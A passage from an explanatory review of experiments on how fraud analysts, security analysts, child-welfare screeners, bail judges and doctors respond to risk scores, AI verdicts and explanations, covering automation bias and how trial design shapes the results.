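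But the same adjustment gives 72.1% for the 2021 analysts with the score shown, still a drop of 5 points. If half the payments in 2022 had been fraudulent, accuracy would have risen from about 65% to 69%. So the fraud rate explains why the accuracy levels differ, but arithmetic alone does not explain why accuracy fell in one experiment and rose in the other.

The fraud rate could also have changed how the analysts behaved. At work, most payments in the review band are legitimate, but in the 2021 sample, half the payments with these middling scores were fraudulent. An experienced analyst who had correctly learned that a payment scored 550 is usually legitimate would approve too many frauds in the sample. This fits the fall in fraud caught, from 36% to 25%, but not the rise in false alarms.

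Chance is a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement. The 2021 experiment had only about 100 frauds and 100 legitimate payments in each of the first two stages, and neither the change in fraud caught nor the change in false alarms was statistically significant. The rise in false alarms from 15.7% to 19.6% would have disappeared if the analysts had approved four more legitimate payments.

The conclusions also depend on the measure used. Judged only by accuracy, the score seems harmful in 2021 and helpful in 2022, but the 2022 experiment showed no clear effect on money.

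Both experiments also ran the stages in the same order, with the score hidden first. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give each display to a separate group, so they assigned payments to the stages at random. This made the cases comparable, but the effects of practice and fatigue could not be separated from the effect of the display. In 2022, approvals rose from 71.7% with the data alone to 80.8% with the score, and reached about 86% in the last stages. The analysts might have gradually approved more payments even without the score, so it may not explain all of the first increase.

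The 2022 result is more informative about this retailer because the sample was larger and the conditions more realistic. It provides fairly good evidence that the score reduced escalations and false alarms, weaker evidence that it did not worsen fraud detection, and no clear evidence that it saved money. Statistically controlling for differences between the three analysts did not change the findings on time and accuracy, but it cannot show how other analysts would respond.

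Neither experiment isolates anchoring, because neither showed the same payment with different scores. The narrow review band also limits how far the results apply to a bank. A score of 560 gives an analyst little reason to change her mind, but a money-laundering investigator may see a 6 or a 91, which could influence her more, whether the score is right or wrong.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model may pick up the same signals as the analysts, so that the score saves time without adding much new information. If so, the analysts would be right to use it as a shortcut, but they would have less reason to feel surer when it agreed with them, because they would be counting the same signals twice, as described earlier.

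### Adding an explanation

The bank's planners wanted explanations for puzzling scores. The fraud experiments tested whether explanations improve decisions. Both experiments used LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. All three methods estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. Analysts saw the six inputs with the largest effects, marked red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away.

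In 2021, Jesus and colleagues found that accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations and 51% with the score alone, but the difference was not significant. Kappa recovered to 0.53 with LIME but only to 0.15 with TreeSHAP, again on a small set of shared payments.

The 2022 experiment added two controls. In one, the explanations named inputs chosen at random. In the other, they named irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. If explanations help because of what they contain, the real ones should help more than these.

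| Analysts saw the score and | Average time | Fraud caught | False alarms | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| random inputs | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| irrelevant details | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

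None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy, fraud caught or money lost compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Random and irrelevant explanations led to similar losses, so there is no sign that the content of the real ones improved decisions.

The analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation than with the score alone. This could be chance, or part of the drift towards approving more transactions, since the explanations came last. But each stage had only about 75 frauds, too few to rule out a real fall of ten points, so a retailer should be wary of assuming that explanations are harmless.

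Real explanations made the analysts feel better about their work. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, although LIME had the highest losses in the table. They could also tell that the random and irrelevant explanations were flawed, and said the information they had was worse than when they saw no explanation, but they did not escalate more payments. A bank that asks its investigators whether they like an explanation will therefore learn little about whether it helps them.

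In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described using the explanations in different ways. One looked further into an explanation only if similar ones had consistently matched the analyst's own experience. Another gave up on those that made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and checked them against the data. A bank would want a reviewer to do this, but it takes time, and in this experiment the extra time did not lead to better decisions.

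*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an earlier experiment, gives some idea of how explanations direct attention. The participants were 159 people with basic knowledge of machine learning, mostly students, who judged simplified alerts. All of them saw the model's confidence score, but they did not always see an explanation produced with SHAP, the family of methods that includes TreeSHAP. In the first part, 102 undergraduates judged whether the model was right that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They were correct 59% of the time before seeing the explanation and 61% after. A further test found that any true difference was probably smaller than 5 points.

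In the second part, participants predicted whether school pupils would pass mathematics and wrote down their reasons. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people who saw no explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw an explanation that gave absences a large weight. Weerts and colleagues found a similar shift for five of the fourteen pupils. They found no case in which an explanation made people overlook something that others had used, though written reasons are a weak test of that.

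The explanations changed which evidence people considered but had no measurable effect on how often people were right. The explanations could have helped in some cases and misled people in others, with these effects cancelling out in the average.

Explanations could work better in another form. The fraud analysts asked for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been, and for a screen that put the important facts in one place. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a related experiment on matching research papers to suitable reviewers. Standard explanations made participants more confident but less accurate. A tool that highlighted similar passages, without explaining the model, worked better than either the standard explanations or the score alone. The result is promising but tentative, because the participants were stand-ins doing a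 simplified task.

### Security analysts who see an AI's verdict

Newer systems give analysts a written verdict from an AI instead of a number. There is little controlled evidence on how this affects money-laundering investigators. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports. Six experienced investigators rated its drafts for accuracy and time saved, but these ratings do not show whether a draft changes an investigator's decision. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists a controlled study of reviewers' accuracy, speed and over-reliance among the research the field still needs.

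*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in email security. It tested a Microsoft product that judges whether emails reported by staff are malicious, and Bono works at Microsoft. The experiment randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, which avoids the fixed order of the fraud experiments. The first group saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged placed first. The second group got the emails in the same order but saw no verdicts. The third group also saw no verdicts and got its emails in random order.

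Each analyst reviewed 25 emails. The AI had classified all of the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue by changing the verdict and its explanation. The AI now appeared to have cleared one malicious email and flagged one harmless one.

| | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the malicious email that the AI had cleared | 46% | 17% |
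| Wrongly flagged the harmless email that the AI had flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly cleared harmless emails that the AI had cleared | 86% | 65% |

The 29-point difference in the first row is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These analysts were more likely to catch the malicious email when they could not see the AI's verdict, as automation bias predicts. The 6-point difference in the second row was not significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts without question, but each person saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the study could have missed an increase of 15 points or more.

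Some of the 29 points may come from the order of the emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts reached the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones, and may have stopped expecting trouble by then. Comparing them with the group that had the same order without verdicts could separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the order, but Bono does not report how often that group missed this email.

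The analysts seem to have had good reason to rely on the verdict. They had been told, accurately, that 95% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The experiment awarded four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. The AI had cleared 20 emails, 19 of them harmless. At the rates above, analysts who saw the verdicts would average about 18.5 points on these 20 emails, and those who saw none would average about 15.7. An analyst who copied the AI every time would score 19.

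Following the AI was sensible by the experiment's own scoring, even though it let more attacks through. But hiding the AI's verdict gives the better result on these 20 emails if catching a malicious email is worth more than about 14 times as much as clearing a harmless one. That may well be true for a company that could lose its payroll system to one phishing email.

Bono recommends that analysts not review the emails the AI clears, because they will mostly agree with it. The European bank's auto-close design works the same way. But analysts who could not see the AI's verdict caught 83% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, so reviewing cleared emails can find the AI's mistakes if the reviewers don't know what it decided. Those analysts also flagged 35% of the harmless emails, which means a lot of wasted work.

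## Child-welfare screeners and courts given risk scores

In 2016 and 2017, a software fault gave staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores on some real calls. These errors were accidental, unlike the ones Bono planted among the security analysts' emails. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores staff should have seen, so they could check how far staff had followed the wrong ones.

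### The hotline and its score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker knows what the caller said and can search county records on the family, which contain hundreds of items. Few people could use all of that well on every call, so in August 2016 the county added a tool that condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20.

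Two models produce the score. For each child, one estimates the chance of another call to the hotline, and the other the chance that the county will remove the child from home. The tool converts each estimate into a number from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest number for any child on the call. If two children score 6 and 9 for another call, and 4 and 12 for removal, the screen shows 12. When any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory" label, which the worker can still override with a supervisor's approval.

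The fault was in the database queries that fed the models. Some returned zero where they should have returned a count or a "yes", so a model could score a family with earlier child-welfare cases as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues reran the models on the corrected records and compared the new scores with those shown to workers. The two were usually the same or close, but some of the scores shown had been much too low and others too high.

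The researchers excluded calls with no score, calls the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, some from before the county started using the tool and some from after.

### How far the workers followed wrong scores

The workers did use the tool, and it changed which calls they investigated. The share they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many calls as it has staff for. The table shows what happened to the highest-scoring calls.

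| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should carry the "mandatory" label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should carry the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Screen showed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |

Workers overrode about a third of the labels they saw and 43% of the mistaken ones, although each override needed a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers could often tell when the tool was wrong.

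The same figures also suggest that the mistaken labels had some influence. Workers investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled calls. Before the tool existed, they had investigated almost the same share of the highest-risk calls, but the wrongly labelled calls were less risky by the model's corrected estimate. Workers would presumably have investigated fewer of them without the label, but nobody knows how many fewer because no one handled the same calls without it.

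Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at about the same rate. Even when a call deserved the "mandatory" label and the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, they were about as likely to investigate as when the score was right.

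These extra investigations seem to have been well chosen. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families in the 11-to-15 band, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others.

The hotline workers therefore avoided most errors of omission but fewer errors of commission. Outside the top band, they investigated overrated calls about as often as correctly rated ones. The security analysts showed the reverse pattern. One possible explanation is that an old case in the records gives a call worker a definite reason to investigate, while a clean record gives a weaker reason not to.

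The researchers recovered the correct scores by recalculating them, but some mismatches with the original scores came from changes in the records rather than from the fault. As a case develops, for example, the county may name a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations led to changes that raised the recalculated scores, the first scores of investigated calls would look too low, and the workers would seem more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did. The 30-point gap is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but some of it could be.

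The workers were also unusually well placed to catch the errors. They heard about the allegation directly, and they could still see the correct records when the model received zeros. They had learned the job before the score existed, whereas people who start after a tool is introduced may never learn to read the records without it.

The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have noticed "earlier cases: 0" for a family she knew had earlier cases. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

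Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) extended the analysis and found that the tool did not change racial or socioeconomic disparities in the county's decisions. Those disparities were much smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

### A randomised trial in child protection

The hotline study compares periods and types of call, so something other than the score may explain part of what it found. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county (N = 4,681). Staff could look up scores only for a randomly selected group of the reported families. The scores ran from 1 to 20 and this time estimated the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years.

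Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate. When the score was available, they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. They investigated about 30% of reports, and access to the score did not change the overall rate. But children in the group where teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. These admissions are a better test than agreement between staff and model, because hospitals recorded the injuries independently of the county's decisions.

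The teams achieved this without investigating more of the high-scoring children. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. If the researchers had measured only how often decisions matched the score, they might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes teams took during their discussions. The notes suggest that teams paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances when the score was available. The score already summarised the family's past, so teams may have spent less effort looking up that history and more on how the new allegation fitted with it. A family might score high because of cases from eight years ago but have no new problem that an investigation could fix, while a family with a moderate score might have a violent new partner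 in the home.

A visible score can thus direct attention towards evidence the model lacks, as well as away from it. The hospital result is strong evidence that access to the score helped in this county. The explanation of how it helped is less certain because it relies on a computer analysis of meeting notes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, but they relied on simulations because legal and practical constraints prevented them from letting an algorithm decide.

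In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. An average over all scores can therefore hide a strong influence on a few cases. The finding also adds to the doubt about the card-fraud experiments, because the analysts in them saw mostly mid-range scores.

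### Lay people shown altered scores

An online experiment from 2019 showed the same criminal defendant's case with different scores, which neither child-welfare study did. The participants were paid internet workers in the United States who did not need legal training. The score was COMPAS, a commercial rating that many US state courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

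In a first experiment, 225 participants read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal history. A third of the participants saw only the profiles, a third also saw the real COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with a warning about possible bias against minorities. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and earned a bonus if they got more than 65% right.

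Participants who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the score and 53.5% for those who also saw the warning. None of these differences was significant. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it.

A second experiment used the same defendants but showed one group COMPAS scores lowered by 3 points and the other group scores raised by 3, with all scores kept between 0 and 10. Participants then rated each defendant's risk themselves. Their ratings averaged 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised scores, a difference of 2.08 points (p < 0.0001).

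The displayed scores were never more than 6 points apart, so the ratings moved by at least 35% of the gap. The researchers put the average movement at 57%, and either figure is a large effect.

It is harder to say how much of this was bias, because participants believed the scores were real, and a real COMPAS score is better than their own guesses. A shift of 35% to 57% isn't obviously excessive when the benchmark for good independent advice is about 50%. The experiment does show that these participants did not detect errors of 3 points, but they had only one paragraph to check the scores against, while the hotline workers could open the family's records.

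The two experiments are also compatible with each other, because a score can change a person's rating a lot without changing her verdict. She might raise her rating from 6 to 8 and still answer "yes, he will reoffend", as she would have done without the score. Ratings are therefore a sensitive measure of influence but a poor guide to what will happen to a defendant.

### A judge with and without a real score

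Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested a real score on a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, the judge holds a short hearing to decide whether the person can go free until the case is settled. The judge can accept a signed promise to return to court or demand a cash deposit, known as cash bail.

The Public Safety Assessment is meant to help with this decision. It rates, from 1 to 6, the risks that the person will miss a court date and commit a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A fixed formula then combines the ratings with other considerations and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail.

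Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. A clerk had assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so the choice was effectively random. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details of the person's job, family and record. The judge could ignore the recommendation.

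The first analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, which began in mid-2017. The judge demanded cash in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it, a difference with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Imai and colleagues conclude that the assessment had little overall effect. They also saw hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, though the raw differences between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

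A total can stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how the judge decided under each recommendation. Its counts, from a slightly updated version of the data, give the following rates.

| The assessment recommended | Judge demanded cash, score hidden | Judge demanded cash, score shown |
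|---|---|---|
| Cash | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Seeing the assessment led the judge to demand cash bail more often when it was recommended and less often when it was not. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the score's influence is easy to miss in the total. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) that chance alone would seldom produce.

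A bank could make the same mistake. If high scores led investigators to escalate 20 more alerts a month and low scores led them to close 20 more, its escalation rate would not change.

Whether the judge's decisions got better is harder to establish. A person who stays in jail because she cannot pay might have come back to court if released, but nobody can observe that. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the two conditions anyway. They count two kinds of mistake: accepting a signature from someone who then offends, and demanding cash from someone who would not have offended. Because chance decided which cases had a printout, the share of people who would not offend on a signature should be about the same in both groups. Each such person the judge releases is therefore one mistake fewer, which gives:

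change in mistakes = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not offend

The court can observe both terms on the right. In the first analysis, when the judge did not have the printout, 22.4% of all arrested people were released on a signature and committed a new crime, and 52.4% were released and did not. When the judge had the printout, the shares were 21.3% and 53.1%. Mistakes therefore fell by a little under 2 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with the updated data for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and found no significant change for any of the three.

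They also found that the judge would have done worse by following every recommendation, because many more people who would not have offended would have had to post cash bail. The assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. It is therefore less alarming that the judge overrode a quarter of the recommendations even after seeing them.

All of this comes from interim data on one judge, and the researchers describe the later analysis as an illustration of their method. They also could not see everything the lawyers told the judge. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah, whose researchers had all the information available to the judges, including police affidavits. That should make it easier to distinguish the score's influence on the judges from the influence of what they already knew.

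### Why the pull was stronger in some cases

Some of the difference between the online participants and the judge comes from what the researchers changed and measured. The online experiment compared two false scores and recorded ratings on a scale, while the trial compared a true score with no score and recorded a choice between a signature bond and cash bail. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing the score, so showing it could increase agreement only in the other 30%. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, which is about a fifth of the cases that would otherwise have ended in disagreement. That is still less than the 35% to 57% by which the online ratings moved, but comparing these figures is more reasonable than comparing "a large effect" with "little effect".

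Independent evidence is probably the most important remaining reason. The online participants had a paragraph that contained little beyond what COMPAS was likely to use, while the judge had an account of the arrest and the hotline workers had the caller's story. Scores that were too low did the least damage at the hotline, where workers could find the missing facts in the records. A money-laundering investigator with full access to the customer's file is in a similar position if she has time to read it.

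Professional training may help too, but these studies cannot separate its effect from those of evidence and responsibility, because the judge and the hotline workers differed from the online participants in all three. Training did not protect the lawyers in the loaded-dice study. Having done the task without a score, as the hotline workers had, may matter more than a professional title.

An organisation can more easily control how difficult it is to override a score. The judge could ignore the recommendation. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory" label, which may account for part of the rise from 58% to 71%. In a bail experiment with lay people, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that paying participants for correct answers did not make them more sensitive to a machine's advice, but paying them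 to follow the advice did. A bank that makes investigators write a justification only when they disagree with a score gives them an incentive to agree, because disagreeing takes more work. It could ask for a reason in both cases.

Feedback probably matters too, though none of these studies varied it. A judge who sets cash bail that a defendant cannot pay never learns whether that person would have returned to court. A hotline worker who decides not to investigate a family may hear nothing more about them. Both get less feedback than card-fraud analysts, so they can't easily learn which scores to trust.

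### How the design of a trial changes the result

The Dane County judge saw the assessment in half the cases. A court that adopted it would provide it in all of them, and the judge might then treat it differently. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this concern mathematically. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she adopts a recommendation that differs from her own decision. Most earlier work treats responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge, but they let it depend on the experiment.

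In their exposure model, a judge relies on the score more when she sees it more often:

responsiveness = b + a × s

Here *b* is her starting responsiveness, *s* is the share of her cases so far that came with a score, and *a* is how strongly that share affects her. The effect of the score on how often she demands cash is then:

effect = ρ × (b + a × s)

ρ (rho) is the difference between how often the tool recommends cash bail and how often the judge would demand it without the tool. In Dane County the difference was about 11 percentage points, since the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in 25%.

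Now take two identical judges and two ways to run the trial. If each judge sees a score in half her cases, *s* is ½ and the measured effect is ρ(b + a/2). If one judge always sees a score and the other never does, *s* is 1 for the first judge and the measured effect is ρ(b + a). The second design gives the larger result, by

ρ(b + a) − ρ(b + a/2) = aρ/2

With b = 0.1, a = 0.2 and ρ = 11 points, the first design finds an effect of 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 points, and the second finds 11 × 0.3 = 3.3 points. The judges, the tool and the number of cases with a score are the same in both. (The real trial's estimate for cash bail was 0.4 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include either figure.)

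The exposure model can also describe the rise in agreement. The Dane County judge saw the score in half of cases and gave way in about 19% of disagreements, so b + a/2 is about 0.19. If *a* is zero, the judge would have given way just as often with a score in every case, and agreement would still have risen by 5.6 points. If *b* is close to zero, *a* is about 0.38, and showing the score in every case would have doubled the rise to about 11 points. The trial results fit both possibilities equally well because the share of cases with a score never changed.

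Raji and Liu's second model runs the other way. A judge can act on only so many warnings, so her responsiveness falls as she sees more cases marked high risk:

responsiveness = b − a × h

In this model, *h* is the share of all a judge's cases so far that came with a visible "high risk" mark. Suppose the tool marks 40% of cases as high risk, b = 0.4 and a = 0.5. A judge who sees the score in half her cases sees the mark in 20% of them, so her responsiveness is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If she always sees the score, she sees the mark in 40% of cases, and her responsiveness drops to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A trial that shows judges the score in half their cases would therefore overstate the effect of full adoption by 50%.

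The threshold for "high risk" matters for the same reason. If the tool marked 60% of cases as high risk, the judge who always sees the score would have a responsiveness of only 0.1. If a bank lowers its threshold to be cautious, its investigators may stop paying attention to the label, and a trial run with the old threshold would not have revealed this.

In a third model, the judge responds less to the tool after seeing more of its mistakes. Raji and Liu note that this model does not suit bail, where the judge often cannot learn whether the tool was right. They suggest it fits medical diagnosis better.

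Raji and Liu then applied the three models to the Dane County data, with simulated judges. Changing how the scores were divided among the judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. However, the trial included only 154 non-white women, and even a small change can multiply a small estimate. More importantly, the models determined how the simulated judges behaved. The simulations show how much a trial could mislead if real judges behave this way, but they are not evidence that real judges do.

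Imai and colleagues tested whether a score in one case affected the judge's decisions in others, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have detected the problem they describe. The test looked for an effect of the order of the cases, but the share of cases with a score stayed at about half throughout, so a judge who reacted to that share would behave much the same in any order.

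Their models also leave out the possibility that a judge who has seen many printouts learns what the tool tends to recommend and applies it to cases without a printout. The two groups of cases would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the score's influence. Investigators who see scores on half their alerts could learn the scoring model's patterns in the same way.

As a remedy, Raji and Liu propose randomising decision-makers as well as cases. Judges differ in strictness, so a trial with one judge who always sees scores and one who never does could not separate the effect of the score from the difference between the judges. A court would need many judges, and a bank would need many investigators. A large bank could randomly assign investigators to see scores on none, a quarter, half or all of their alerts. If all the groups that see scores respond to them equally, a simpler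 trial that randomises only alerts gives a fair estimate of the effect of showing scores on every alert. If the groups differ, the bank should trust the results from the group that sees scores as often as the bank plans to show them.

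## Doctors reading images with an AI estimate in view

The child-welfare and court studies could not measure how much weight a person gave a score, because nobody recorded what that person thought of the same case without it. Medical researchers can measure this more easily by showing a doctor the same image with and without an AI estimate, then comparing both answers with a cell count or an expert panel's view.

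### Tumour cells and a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, the study of diseased tissue (25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-medical member of staff). Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images. Genetic tests for cancer need enough tumour DNA to work, so a doctor who overestimates this percentage may trust a test that has missed something and choose the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates often differ a lot.

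The participants first judged all the images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again while the screen showed an AI's estimate and a picture of the cells it had detected. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
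| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight on the participant's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right verdicts lost after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The estimates were more accurate with the AI than without it (p < 0.01). To find out how participants had combined the two numbers, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression, which allows for some people giving higher estimates than others across the board. For all images together, it gave:

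final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Each coefficient is the change in the final estimate when one input rises by a point and the other stays the same. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's estimate is 40% instead of 20%, the model predicts a final estimate about 9 points higher (0.44 × 20). The increase is about 8 points without the countdown and nearly 10 with it, so time pressure adds a point or two to the AI's effect in this example. A separate measure of reliance also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

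### How much weight is right

A pathologist who gives the AI some weight is doing the sensible thing, because two imperfect estimates are usually better than one. If their errors are independent and neither runs consistently high or low, the best weight is:

weight on the AI = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the doctor and the AI each have a typical error of 15 points, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the doctor's error stays at 15, the best weight rises to 0.69 when the AI's typical error is 10 points and falls to 0.2 when it is 30. An overall weight of 0.44 is therefore not obviously too high for an AI that helped on average. But this AI was excellent on some images and poor on others, so the right weight changed from image to image.

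Participants seem to have noticed this to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that people gave bad advice less weight but could not disregard it completely.

The two-week gap makes these weights hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist first guesses 60%, and the AI gives 45%. Two weeks later she ignores the AI, looks again and guesses 50%. She has moved 10 of the 15 points towards the AI's estimate, which counts as a weight of 0.67. Both the AI and a fresh look tend towards the truth, so the regression would give the AI a positive weight even if everyone ignored it, and a higher one when the AI was the more accurate of the two. The rise under time pressure has a similar weakness, because hurried first estimates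 are noisier and a regression gives noisy inputs less weight. A comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI would show how much of the 0.44 is real influence.

### The mistakes that followed wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (7%), the participant had been on the correct side when working alone but moved to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, the participant moved from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI. More assessments therefore changed for the worse than for the better, even though the average estimate improved, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the true percentage and still cross to the wrong side of 25%.

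The 7% rate is in line with the 6% to 11% other medical studies have reported, but it understates how often people followed wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right and this mistake could not happen. However, some of the 38 participants' changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, particularly on images close to 25%.

The countdown did not make these mistakes more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues suggest it made them worse, since the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, that difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance than that it makes the resulting mistakes more serious.

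More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignored its estimate) to 1 (adopted it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 between people with under 5 years and people with over 15, though only two participants were in the lowest band. Reliance was also slightly lower among people who had felt confident when judging alone, and higher among those who felt confident when using the AI. Cause and effect may run in either direction in the last result, because an AI that agrees with a doctor can make her surer of her answer.

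### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which experience gave much less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category for each image and presented it as a suggestion from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

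| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large falls between the columns combine the accuracy gained from right suggestions with the accuracy lost to wrong ones, so they don't measure the harm of showing a suggestion compared with showing none. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right unaided, wrong suggestions would account for about 40 of the 60 points and right suggestions for about 20.

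*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also shows a benefit of experience. Nine readers looked for weak bulges in the brain's arteries on scans with and without false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI and 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group was so small that one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change the result, but it matches those for mammograms and tumour cells.

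This experiment may be the closest of the three to a bank's alerts, because most "high" alerts are false alarms too. An inexperienced investigator might find something suspicious in an ordinary account because the alert was marked "high".

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found what looks like the opposite. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. An AI estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the X-ray alone. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these estimates and whether they saw the patient's history. For each condition, radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

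The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, their answers were 18% closer to the AI's on average, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

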